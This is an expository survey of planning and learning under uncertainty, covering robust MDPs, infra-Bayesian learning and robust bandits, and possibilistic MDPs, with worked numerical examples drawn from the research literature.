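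The proof turns the road network into a robust MDP with one state per town and no choices for the agent. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at home and nothing elsewhere. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of arriving in it. The arrival requirement links the states, so the set is not rectangular. It also means that the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of towns, n. The agent's return is therefore at least 1 / (1 − γⁿ), which is 2.91 with four towns and γ = 0.9. Nature can reduce the return to this bound only if the agent takes exactly n steps to get home every time, which requires the network to have a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether such a cycle exists.

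Badings and colleagues report that planners can solve robust MDPs in polynomial time if the set of possible transition probabilities is convex and rectangular. However, robust value iteration needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This number is manageable for any fixed γ but grows without limit as γ approaches 1. According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first convex optimisation formulation of these problems in 2024, which might eventually lead to a general proof of polynomial-time solvability. The formulation is not yet practical because its coefficients can be exponentially large.

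Computational hardness does not clearly favour the single-probability view either. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best worst-case return over just two transition tables is NP-hard, and so is finding the policy with the best average return when the two tables are equally likely. A prior over models replaces the minimum with an average, but the planner must still consider how one policy performs under several models at once.

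### When nature chooses

A robust MDP also has to specify when nature chooses. A car's mass stays the same throughout a journey, so nature should choose it once. The grip of the road may change from one bend to the next, in which case nature could choose it again at every step.

The fork from the first section shows how much this matters. Left leads to the good state with probability p and right leads there with probability 1 − p. Suppose now that p is either 0 or 1, so one direction always works and the other never does. With γ = 0.9, the agent's best guaranteed return depends on when nature chooses p:

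| When nature chooses p | Best guaranteed return |
| --- | --- |
| Once, before the first step | 4.29 |
| At every visit to the fork, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| At every visit to the fork, after seeing the agent's action | 0 |

If nature chooses the transition probabilities once, the agent can toss a coin at the first visit, see where it ends up, and choose the right action on every later visit. If nature chooses again at every visit, the agent learns nothing from past results and can do no better than toss a coin each time. If nature also sees the agent's action before choosing, it can always send the agent to the bad state.

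Grand-Clément uses this example to show that a robust agent may have to remember its history, unlike an agent in an ordinary MDP. The agent needs memory to earn 4.29, since the best policy without memory guarantees only 2.37.

Allowing p to be anything from 0 to 1 makes the set convex and changes the first row of the table. Nature can then choose p = 0.5, which makes the two directions equally good and leaves the agent nothing useful to learn, so the guaranteed return drops to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that when a set is convex, rectangular and closed, some policy without memory is optimal. Against such a policy, nature gains nothing by changing its choice between visits, so the first two rows of the table agree for every set of this kind.

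Convex rectangular robust MDPs are convenient for computation but awkward as a model of ignorance. An agent that solves one has no reason to explore, because nothing it could observe would raise its guaranteed return. A Bayes-adaptive agent does take into account what it may learn. Designers can partly compensate by narrowing the probability intervals as data arrive and solving the problem again, but each plan is still computed as if the intervals would not narrow.

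By the same theorem, if the set is convex and rectangular, the robust policy is an optimal policy of the ordinary MDP with some table in the set. This table is the counterpart of Wald's least favourable prior, and a defender of single probabilities could say that the robust agent behaves as if it believed the table. But this would be an odd belief, since it can change when the rewards do. In the interval example, swapping the values of A and B moves A's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, although the agent has learned nothing about the world.

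The table is also not enough to find the policy. When p can be anything from 0 to 1 at the fork, the relevant table has p = 0.5, and every policy is optimal under that table. This includes "always go left", which earns nothing if p is actually 0. Only the coin toss guarantees 2.37, and the agent needs the whole set of possible tables to determine this.

### A short list of environments, and hidden states

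The fork with only two possible values of p is a multiple-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. This model suits cases where engineers can list the possibilities, such as a robot that has one of three known faults. The environments may even differ in which transitions are possible.

A planner can turn a multiple-environment MDP into a POMDP by adding the environment's index to the state and hiding it from the agent. The agent then needs a prior over the environments to maximise an average return, but some goals do not require one. Suppose one of two buttons opens a door, and which one depends on the environment. An agent that keeps pressing buttons at random will open the door with probability 1 in both environments.

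Badings and colleagues show that the short list can also make a problem easier. The task is to find a policy that, with probability 1, meets a condition on an infinite run, such as returning to a charging point again and again. For parity objectives, a broad class of these conditions, no algorithm can solve the problem for every POMDP, but an algorithm can solve it for every multiple-environment MDP. In a multiple-environment MDP, the hidden environment never changes during a run, whereas the hidden state of a general POMDP can.

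Uncertain POMDPs combine hidden states with sets of probabilities, which can cover the sensors as well as the transitions. For the robot in the corridor, two "blocked" readings from a sensor that was right 80% of the time raised the belief in an obstacle to about 0.94. If the engineers know only that the sensor's accuracy is between 70% and 90%, the belief after two readings could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.99. The robot then has to track a set of beliefs instead of one and choose actions that do well across that set.

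Existing methods for uncertain POMDPs either look for the worst case during each belief update or restrict the agent to policies with limited memory and use convex optimisation. In 2023 Badings and colleagues knew of no results on the exact complexity of uncertain POMDPs. These problems cannot be easier than ordinary POMDPs, which are the special case where the set contains just one model. Even with those precise probabilities, finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general.

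### Limiting how much can go wrong in one state

Designers can make a rectangular model less conservative by letting the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on one another. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the probabilities can vary independently for every state-action pair, and s-rectangular if they can vary independently across states but may be linked across actions within a state.

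Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an estimated 0.6 probability of a success worth 10. If each estimate could be up to 0.2 too high, independently of the other, both actions have a worst-case value of 4. Now suppose the two errors can add up to at most 0.2. If the agent commits to one action, the whole error could fall on that action, so the worst-case value is still 4. But if the agent chooses by tossing a coin, the errors can lower its average probability of success by at most 0.1, so the worst-case value is 5.

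The coin toss helps only if nature has to choose before the coin lands, as in the second row of the fork table. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational. In Grand-Clément's example with two states and whole-number rewards, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. With (s,a)-rectangular sets, the agent never needs to randomise.

Randomising makes each step of value iteration take more computation, since the program has to solve a small game in every state. Earlier methods often used a general-purpose commercial solver for this game, which restricted them mainly to small problems. Ho and colleagues split the game into a simpler calculation for each action, which finds the smallest change in the action's probabilities that would lower its value to a given level. The value of the state is the lowest level to which nature can lower all the actions at once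 without exceeding its total allowance. In the example, lowering both actions to 5 takes a change of 0.1 for each, which uses the whole allowance of 0.2.

Ho and colleagues report that, for several common measures of change in transition probabilities, their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs. Computing time is therefore a much weaker reason than before to prefer the more cautious (s,a)-rectangular sets.

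### Systems with many parts

In large systems, the number of states is also a problem. In a standard test case, an administrator maintains a network of machines, each either working or broken. Twenty machines have more than a million joint states. But each machine's probability of failing depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours, so a factored MDP can describe the system one machine at a time. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives each part of the system its own set of possible transition probabilities, which also reduces the data needed to estimate them.

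The worst case is harder to compute because the joint probabilities are products. Even if the set for each machine is convex, the set of joint distributions may not be, because averaging two distributions in which the machines are independent can produce one in which they are dependent. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case still lies at a combination of corners when each machine's set has finitely many corners. A program could check every combination, but twenty machines with two corners each have over a million combinations.

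A faster method multiplies the intervals but does not keep track of how the products depend on the original probabilities. Suppose, with ranges from one of the paper's examples, that machine 1 will be working with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and machine 2 with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that both work is then between 0.02 and 0.18, and the probability that only machine 1 works is between 0.14 and 0.54. A worst-case calculation that takes the lowest figure from both ranges gives machine 1 a probability of only 0.16 of working, although the engineers know that it is at least 0.2. If a working machine 1 is worth 10, the method gives a worst case of 1.6 instead of 2.

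Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this error with McCormick inequalities, a tool from optimisation. Since p is at least 0.2 and q is at least 0.1, the product (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) cannot be negative, so pq is at least 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. Three similar inequalities use the other limits. All four are linear in p and q, so a linear program can use them to constrain the joint probabilities in terms of the original ones. In this example they give the correct worst case of 2.

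In larger problems, these inequalities may still allow some impossible distributions. However, the relaxed set always contains the true set, so the calculated value can be too low but never too high. This makes the method suitable for safety guarantees, though somewhat more cautious than necessary.

### Policies that tie in the worst case

Robust planning compares policies only by their worst case, so it can rank a good policy and a poor one equally. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. Action 1 gets it there with probability x and action 2 with probability 2x, where x is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, x is 0 and neither action works, so every policy has a guaranteed return of 0. But action 2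 is better for every other value of x. With γ = 0.9 and x = 0.5, always choosing action 2 gives a return of 6.2, while always choosing action 1 gives 4.5.

Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm finds one by running robust value iteration and keeping the policies with the highest worst-case return. From these it selects the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns improve as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and how slowly they decline as the probabilities move away from the best case.

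In one set of experiments, a robot crossed a slippery grid. For each direction it had two actions with the same worst-case probability of slipping, but one of them might slip less often. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, tended to keep whichever action came first in its input. It chose the better action in 85–90% of states when that action always came first, but in only 21–23% when it always came second. A second run based on the best case raised the figure to 100%. On a grid of 10,000 states, the extra run increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 55.

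Abate and colleagues designed the two actions to tie, so their experiment does not measure how often ties occur in practice. Ties are likely to be common when the sets are wide, because many policies may then have the same very bad worst case. Their algorithm reverses the order of Levi's two-step rule by putting security first, so it cannot choose a policy whose worst case is slightly below the best, even if that policy does far better under every other model. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst cases are nearly optimal. The designer would then have to decide how much guaranteed return to give up.

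## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent learns well if its prior gives the true model some weight, and a robust agent's guarantee holds if its set of transition tables contains the true one. Both depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning designed to work under a weaker assumption. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, presented it in 2020 in a series of online posts beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

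### Why the truth may be missing

The best-known guarantee for Bayesian learning is a theorem about the merging of opinions. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, the agent's predictions eventually come close to the true probabilities, at least for the policy it is following. Otherwise, the theorem does not apply, and the predictions may never settle.

Suppose an agent has the flat Beta(1,1) prior for a coin's chance of heads, but a hidden machine makes the coin land in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails, which lowers this to 0.34 just before a run of 64 heads. The estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the start of every run of tails, a bookmaker who knew the pattern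 could sell the agent a 60p ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads, and the agent would never learn to refuse.

A false model can still be useful. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, the same agent would settle on 1/2, which is the best estimate for anyone who treats the tosses as independent. A designer could also add a hypothesis about doubling runs, once someone had noticed them. But in an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that a designer cannot keep adding hypotheses until one describes the world in full. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself, while the world contains the agent and often others just as complex. A Bayesian agent is nevertheless certain that one of its hypotheses does describe the world in full, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief".

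### Two players who learn about each other

The same difficulty arises in small games. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game between Alice and Bob, who both know the rules. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes that it belongs to some class H. But a strategy that learns to do well against every member of H may not belong to H. If both players use such a strategy, each player's assumption about the other is false.

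For example, suppose they play matching pennies, and H contains every strategy that shows heads with some fixed probability. To exploit any such opponent, Alice has to count how often Bob shows heads and adjust her play. But then she does not show heads with a fixed probability, so Bob's assumption about her is false. The players could enlarge H to include strategies that count and adjust, but doing well against those may take a more elaborate strategy that lies outside the enlarged H.

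The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains its own learner. The "grain" is the positive probability that a prior gives to the truth. Researchers have made some progress using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents reason about other agents with access to the same device, but Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open. In the interview, Kosoy objects that the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what kind of prior to use, which is a strange assumption about players who are trying to understand each other.

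### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. In an example from the interview, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this a probability of 1, including distributions whose odd-numbered bits follow a rule that no computer could work out. The agent has many such hypotheses and, as in Bayesian learning, a prior that gives each one a weight. Within each set, the agent assigns no weights to the distributions and judges a policy by its lowest expected return over them.

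A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and these can distort what the agent learns about the even bits. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under the second, each even bit is 1 with probability 0.3 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. The actual even bits are all 0, and the odd bits, for reasons neither hypothesis covers, have so far all been 1. Each observed pair has probability 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 under the second. After 20 pairs, the agent considers the second hypothesis about 100 times as likely as the first, so it gives the next even bit about a 30% chance of being 1, even though every even bit it has seen was 0.

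A defender of single distributions can reply that the agent should have separate hypotheses for the even and odd bits and combine them freely. That would work here because the two parts are easy to separate, but separation is harder when the part that nobody can model is another agent, whose behaviour may depend on everything else.

Suppose a quizmaster has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent one of them. A right answer wins £1.10, a wrong one loses £1, and the agent may decline to play. Take any single distribution in which the choice of question does not depend on how the agent would answer. For each question, at least one answer has a probability of 1/2 or more, so playing seems to be worth at least 5p. But a quizmaster who can predict the agent will pick a question that it is going to get wrong, if there is one. The agent would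 get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so playing loses 47.5p on average. An agent whose hypothesis leaves the choice of question open allows for this case and declines. (If it could toss a coin that the quizmaster could not predict, it would be right half the time whichever question came up, and playing would be worth 5p after all.)

In a robust MDP, the designer supplies one set and the agent plans for the worst case in that set. An infra-Bayesian agent is similar, but it starts with many candidate sets and has to learn which to rely on.

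### A-measures and how to update them

If an agent simply updates every distribution in a credal set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon plans that it made earlier. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two more numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built and tested a small agent on these lines, set out the definitions for problems with finitely many outcomes. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. If f gives the return of each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

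a(f) = λE[f] + b

where E is the expectation under μ. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation of f is the lowest value that any of them assigns to f. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

An agent can combine infradistributions in two ways. A classical mixture gives each infradistribution a weight and contains every weighted average of one a-measure from each. A Knightian mixture pools all the a-measures in one set, without weights. If two infradistributions give a policy lower expectations of 2 and 6, their classical mixture with equal weights gives it 4, and their Knightian mixture gives it 2. An agent can also nest the two kinds, for example by giving weights to several hypotheses that are each a Knightian mixture.

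When the agent makes an observation, it changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE[(1 − L)g])

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the return of each history. The agent keeps only the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds the return it expected from the excluded histories to the offset. It then rescales the values so that guaranteed returns of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively.

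As an example, suppose a robot comes to a door. If the door is shut, the robot stays outside and earns 0.4. If it is open, the robot goes in, and earns 1 if the corridor behind is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The robot's set contains two distributions:

| | Door shut | Open, corridor clear | Open, corridor blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First distribution | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second distribution | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

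The robot sees that the door is open and updates in three steps:

1. It drops the "shut" column. The first distribution now has a scale of 0.5, with an 80% chance that the corridor is clear, and the second has a scale of 0.8, with a 50% chance.
2. It adds the return expected from a shut door to the offsets, which become 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
3. It rescales. A certain return of 0 now has the values 0.2 and 0.08, so its lower expectation is 0.08. A certain return of 1 has the values 0.7 and 0.88, so its lower expectation is 0.7. Subtracting 0.08 from every value and dividing by 0.62 turns these into 0 and 1.

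| | Scale | Chance that the corridor is clear | Offset | Value of going in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First a-measure | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Second a-measure | 1.29 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |

Going in has a lower expectation of 0.65. Updating each distribution by Bayes' rule would instead have given values of 0.8 and 0.5, and so a lower expectation of 0.5. The scales and offsets record how likely the open door was under each distribution and how much the robot expected to earn if the door was closed, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If the set has only one member, the rescaling removes the offset and the result is exactly Bayes' rule.

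The drawback is that the update depends on rewards. If a shut door had given no reward, both offsets would have been 0, and going in would have had a value of 0.8 under both a-measures. An infra-Bayesian agent has to track the rewards it would have received in histories that did not happen, which a Bayesian agent can ignore.

### Robust bandits

A theory of learning also needs guarantees about how fast an agent learns. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, looked for them in a simple setting that later papers call robust bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In the robust version, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows the class H of hypotheses and how rewards depend on arms and outcomes. Nature secretly picks one hypothesis from H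 to be true, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Nature picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward for that arm and outcome.

Nature may pick a different distribution every time, and may react to what the learner has done.

Regret compares the learner with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will pick. Let V be the highest lower expectation of reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward. Suppose arm A succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and arm B between 0.4 and 0.9, so V is 0.5. If nature always picks 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, a learner that plays A for 1,000 rounds earns 500 on average and has no regret, although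 B would have earned 900.

Agnostic learning, the usual approach when the truth may lie outside the hypotheses, has a stricter benchmark. It assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in some class. If the class includes "always play B", the learner in the example has a regret of 400. Learners often cannot meet this standard. Kosoy and Pathak cite results that meeting it usually takes an impractical amount of data in reinforcement learning, and is easy to prove impossible for bandits with infinite classes of strategies. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) mentions a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

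The robust benchmark is stricter than it looks in the example, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose H also contains the hypothesis that B succeeds with probability at least 0.85. This hypothesis is also true in the example, so a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in H must earn nearly 850. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the true hypotheses in H are more informative.

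With only a few arms, the learner does not need the new theory. The best single arm in hindsight earns at least V per round on average, so an agent that competes with that arm also competes with V. Exp3, an algorithm published in 2002, does this with regret roughly proportional to the square root of the product of T and the number of arms. The results on robust bandits matter when there are very many or infinitely many arms.

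### How fast a learner can improve

Kosoy proved that a learner can keep its total regret over T rounds roughly proportional to √T for a large class of robust bandits in which linear equations define the credal sets. Regret per round therefore shrinks over time. If total regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, it will be about 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. The bound grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class but does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. It becomes very large if the equations meet the edge of the set of all distributions at a shallow angle. No learner can achieve a better rate than √T in general, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the limit.

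Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear and extended the theory to decisions with several steps. They treat a whole episode as one round, so an "arm" is a policy and an "outcome" is everything that happens in the episode. Their analysis uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret the learner might incur under hypotheses it cannot yet distinguish from its current estimate. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the estimate improves, and the learner can make good estimates, then total regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this rate.

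Appel and Kosoy make the estimates with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits on average whenever the odds conflict with it. No bettor can end up with more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot conflict with a true hypothesis for long. If the largest possible error in one round is 1 and there are a million hypotheses, the total error stays below about 20 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

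A partial hypothesis can also allow predictions that are too optimistic. If the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, then a prediction of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the odds overestimate the reward.

Appel and Kosoy obtained a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for learning a robust MDP with S states and A actions over T episodes of H steps. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) rather than √T. At a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. But the new bound grows much faster with the number of states, so it becomes lower than the earlier one only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms and allows for a difference in how the two bounds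 scale rewards. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first case with both a √T guarantee and a learner that runs in polynomial time. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, each of any dimension, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, and nature may pick any distribution whose average satisfies them.

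Their simpler algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of arm and average outcome that the learner currently thinks possible. The learner picks the arm with the best worst case among these and plays it for a block of n rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n enlargements can occur. In blocks without an enlargement, the learner earns nearly V per round, with a shortfall of about 1/√n because of noise. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, the shortfalls add up to about 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner may never discover everything that nature could do, but possibilities that nature never uses do not add to the shortfall.

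An improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly conflict with the ellipsoid, which reduces the total to about 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement using Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

Any of three small changes to the problem makes finding the best arm NP-hard, even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. This happens if the arms form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), if the equations may multiply arms and outcomes together, or if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball. The last change is the most worrying, because a simplex is the natural shape when each outcome belongs to one of several categories and the average outcome is a list of their probabilities. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

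### How much a hypothesis can afford to leave out

The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on partial hypotheses being easier to obtain than full ones. Appel and Kosoy write only that partial hypotheses "may be much easier to specify and learn" in rich environments. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people in the house are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did before, so a set of distributions describes them better.

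Critics doubt that this saves much work, because they expect an infra-Bayesian agent to need hypotheses almost as infeasibly detailed as a Bayesian agent's before it can act well. They also find its focus on the worst case needlessly paranoid. For example, suppose the robot delivers a tray safely 95% of the time if nobody gets in its way, and never if somebody does. The hypothesis that people may do anything at all is certainly true, but under it the robot's guaranteed success rate is zero, which gives it no reason to attempt the delivery. If the designer adds the assumption that people get in the way at most 10% of the time, the guaranteed rate rises to 85.5%, but that assumption will be false on the evening of a party.

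The critics are right that a hypothesis has to exclude a great deal to be useful. But a bound of 10% still assumes far less than a full model of everyone in the house, and the agent can hold several bounds at once. Suppose H includes bounds of 10%, 30% and 60%, and people get in the way 25% of the time. The 30% and 60% bounds are then true, and a learner with low regret does about as well as the 30% bound guarantees, a success rate of 66.5%. The designer therefore needs only one hypothesis in H that is both true and informative. A Bayesian could also use several rates, but would have to add assumptions about when people get in the way and how they react to the robot.

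The theorems all take H as given, so none of them shows that designers can write down such a class for a real house. The efficient learner handles only linear equations in balls, and Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems in which the state never changes. For the household robot, someone would still have to find limits on human behaviour that are tight enough to be useful and hold on every evening of the year.

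## Possibility theory and planning with ordered degrees

A designer who cannot say how often people will get in a household robot's way may still know that an empty kitchen is more plausible than a crowded one. Possibility theory represents knowledge of this kind. Lotfi Zadeh introduced it in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade later built a theory of decision on it.

*Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (Drougard, Farges and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a robot that enters a room for the first time and has to find the exit. The exit is probably in a wall, but it might be a staircase in the middle of the floor. A Bayesian robot must give the staircase some small probability, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Drougard and colleagues object that no past experience supports a particular number, although the number strongly affects what the robot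 does. In possibility theory, the designer only has to rank the staircase as less plausible than the wall.

### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives each state a degree between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). At least one state must have degree 1, but the degrees need not add up to anything. An event A then has two degrees:

Π(A) = max { π(s) : s in A }

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

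In *Solving sequential collective decision problems under qualitative uncertainty*, Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier (2019) describe the possibility Π(A) as the degree to which A is consistent with what the agent knows, and the necessity N(A) as the degree to which that knowledge implies A. Suppose the robot assigns possibility 1 to a wall exit, 0.5 to a staircase and 0.25 to a ceiling hatch. The wall exit then has necessity 0.5. "Staircase or hatch" has possibility 0.5, the larger of the two degrees. An event can have a necessity above 0 only if its possibility is 1.

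An agent that knows nothing gives every state degree 1, so every event that might or might not happen has possibility 1 and necessity 0. Da Costa Pereira, Garcia and colleagues (1997), in *Planning with Graded Nondeterministic Actions*, point out that equal possibilities give a pair of states the same degree as a single state, while equal probabilities make the pair twice as probable, which is already a substantial claim.

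The cube factory is a problem for the principle of indifference but not for possibility theory. If every side length is fully possible, so is every face area and every volume. The claim that a cube's side is at most half a metre therefore has possibility 1 and necessity 0, whether the agent describes the cubes by side length, face area or volume.

### Possibility as a set of probabilities

If the degrees are numerical and not just ranks, possibility is an upper bound on probability and necessity is a lower bound. *Distributed Possibilistic Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) treats the gap between them as a measure of ignorance. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives no event a probability above its possibility. For the robot in the room, the set contains the distributions that give a wall exit a probability of at least 0.5 and a hatch a probability of at most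 0.25.

Only some credal sets have this form. Because every event has either possibility 1 or necessity 0, each range of probabilities must start at 0 or end at 1. The forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 would have to widen the range to 0–0.6 or 0.3–1.

Possibility theory handles a fair coin even less well. Heads and tails must each have a possibility of at least 0.5, and one of them must have a possibility of 1. Treating the two sides alike means giving both degree 1, which is also how the theory represents a coin that nobody knows anything about. So an agent that applies possibility theory directly to the tosses cannot distinguish Schmeidler's two coins, the example critics use against single probabilities.

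The remedy is to use possibility only for the coin's unknown chance of heads, and probability for the tosses. Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues develop a general framework of this sort in *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (2025), and *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures* (2018) applies the idea to slot machines with fixed but unknown payout chances. Every possible chance of heads starts with degree 1. After some tosses, the agent multiplies each degree by the probability of the observed tosses given that chance, then rescales so that the largest degree is 1 again. A chance of 0.6 has degree 0.96 after one head in two tosses, and 0.002 after 150 heads in 300.

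Unlike an agent with the set of all Beta priors, this one can start from complete ignorance and still learn, because the update lowers the degree of any hypothesis that predicted the data badly. When the agent starts from ignorance, these degrees are just likelihoods, but the method differs from a Bayesian one in how it treats groups of hypotheses. A Bayesian adds up the probabilities in a group, while the possibility of a group is the highest possibility among its members. Using the highest value removes the need for a prior over the members, but a large, flexible group can then look plausible because one member happens to fit the data. The method also needs numerical likelihoods, so it gives up the advantage of working with ranks alone.

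### Cautious and hopeful choices

For decisions with ranked degrees, Dubois and Prade proposed two counterparts of expected utility. Suppose an action leads to outcome x with possibility π(x), and x has a utility u(x) between 0 (worst) and 1 (perfect). Then

pessimistic utility = minₓ max(1 − π(x), u(x))

optimistic utility = maxₓ min(π(x), u(x))

The pessimistic rule values an action by the lowest score among its outcomes. Each outcome x scores at least 1 − π(x), where π(x) is its degree of possibility, so a bad outcome counts in full only if it is fully possible.

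Suppose action *a* gives a perfect outcome with possibility 1 or the worst outcome with possibility 0.25, while action *b* is certain to give an outcome worth 0.5. The perfect outcome scores 1 and the worst one scores max(0.75, 0) = 0.75, so *a* is worth the lower score, 0.75, and is better than *b*. If the possibility of the worst outcome rises to 0.75, the value of *a* falls to 0.25 and *b* is better.

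| Action | Pessimistic utility | Optimistic utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, worst outcome has possibility 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| a, worst outcome has possibility 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An optimist chooses a in both cases. If every degree is 0 or 1, the pessimistic rule is the older version of maximin, which compares choices only by their worst outcomes. Dubois, Prade and the computer scientist Régis Sabbadin derived the two utilities from axioms about preferences, much as Savage did for expected utility.

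### Planning with min and max

Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang (1998), in *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making*, extended the theory to a possibilistic MDP, which has transition possibilities in place of transition probabilities. A sequence of steps is as possible as its least possible step. The planner starts at the end and works backwards. If only the final outcome matters, the pessimistic value of state s at step t is

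Vₜ(s) = maxₐ minₛ′ max(1 − π(s′ | s, a), Vₜ₊₁(s′))

For example, a household robot has to deliver a tray. Delivery on time is worth 1, late delivery 0.5 and a dropped tray 0. The garden path will fully possibly get it there on time, but a fall has possibility 0.75. The kitchen is fully possibly clear, in which case the tray arrives on time, but somebody is in the way with possibility 0.5. The robot can then wait, which surely makes it late, or squeeze past, which may well work but leads to a dropped tray with possibility 0.75. The planner proceeds as follows:

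1. If somebody is in the way, waiting is worth 0.5 and squeezing past is worth max(1 − 0.75, 0) = 0.25, so the robot should wait.
2. A clear kitchen scores 1 and an obstructed one scores max(1 − 0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, so going through the kitchen is worth 0.5.
3. The garden is worth max(1 − 0.75, 0) = 0.25, so the robot should go through the kitchen.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states, as in ordinary planning. Sabbadin and colleagues note that using min and max reduces the computation, because a planner can often reject an action before checking all its outcomes.

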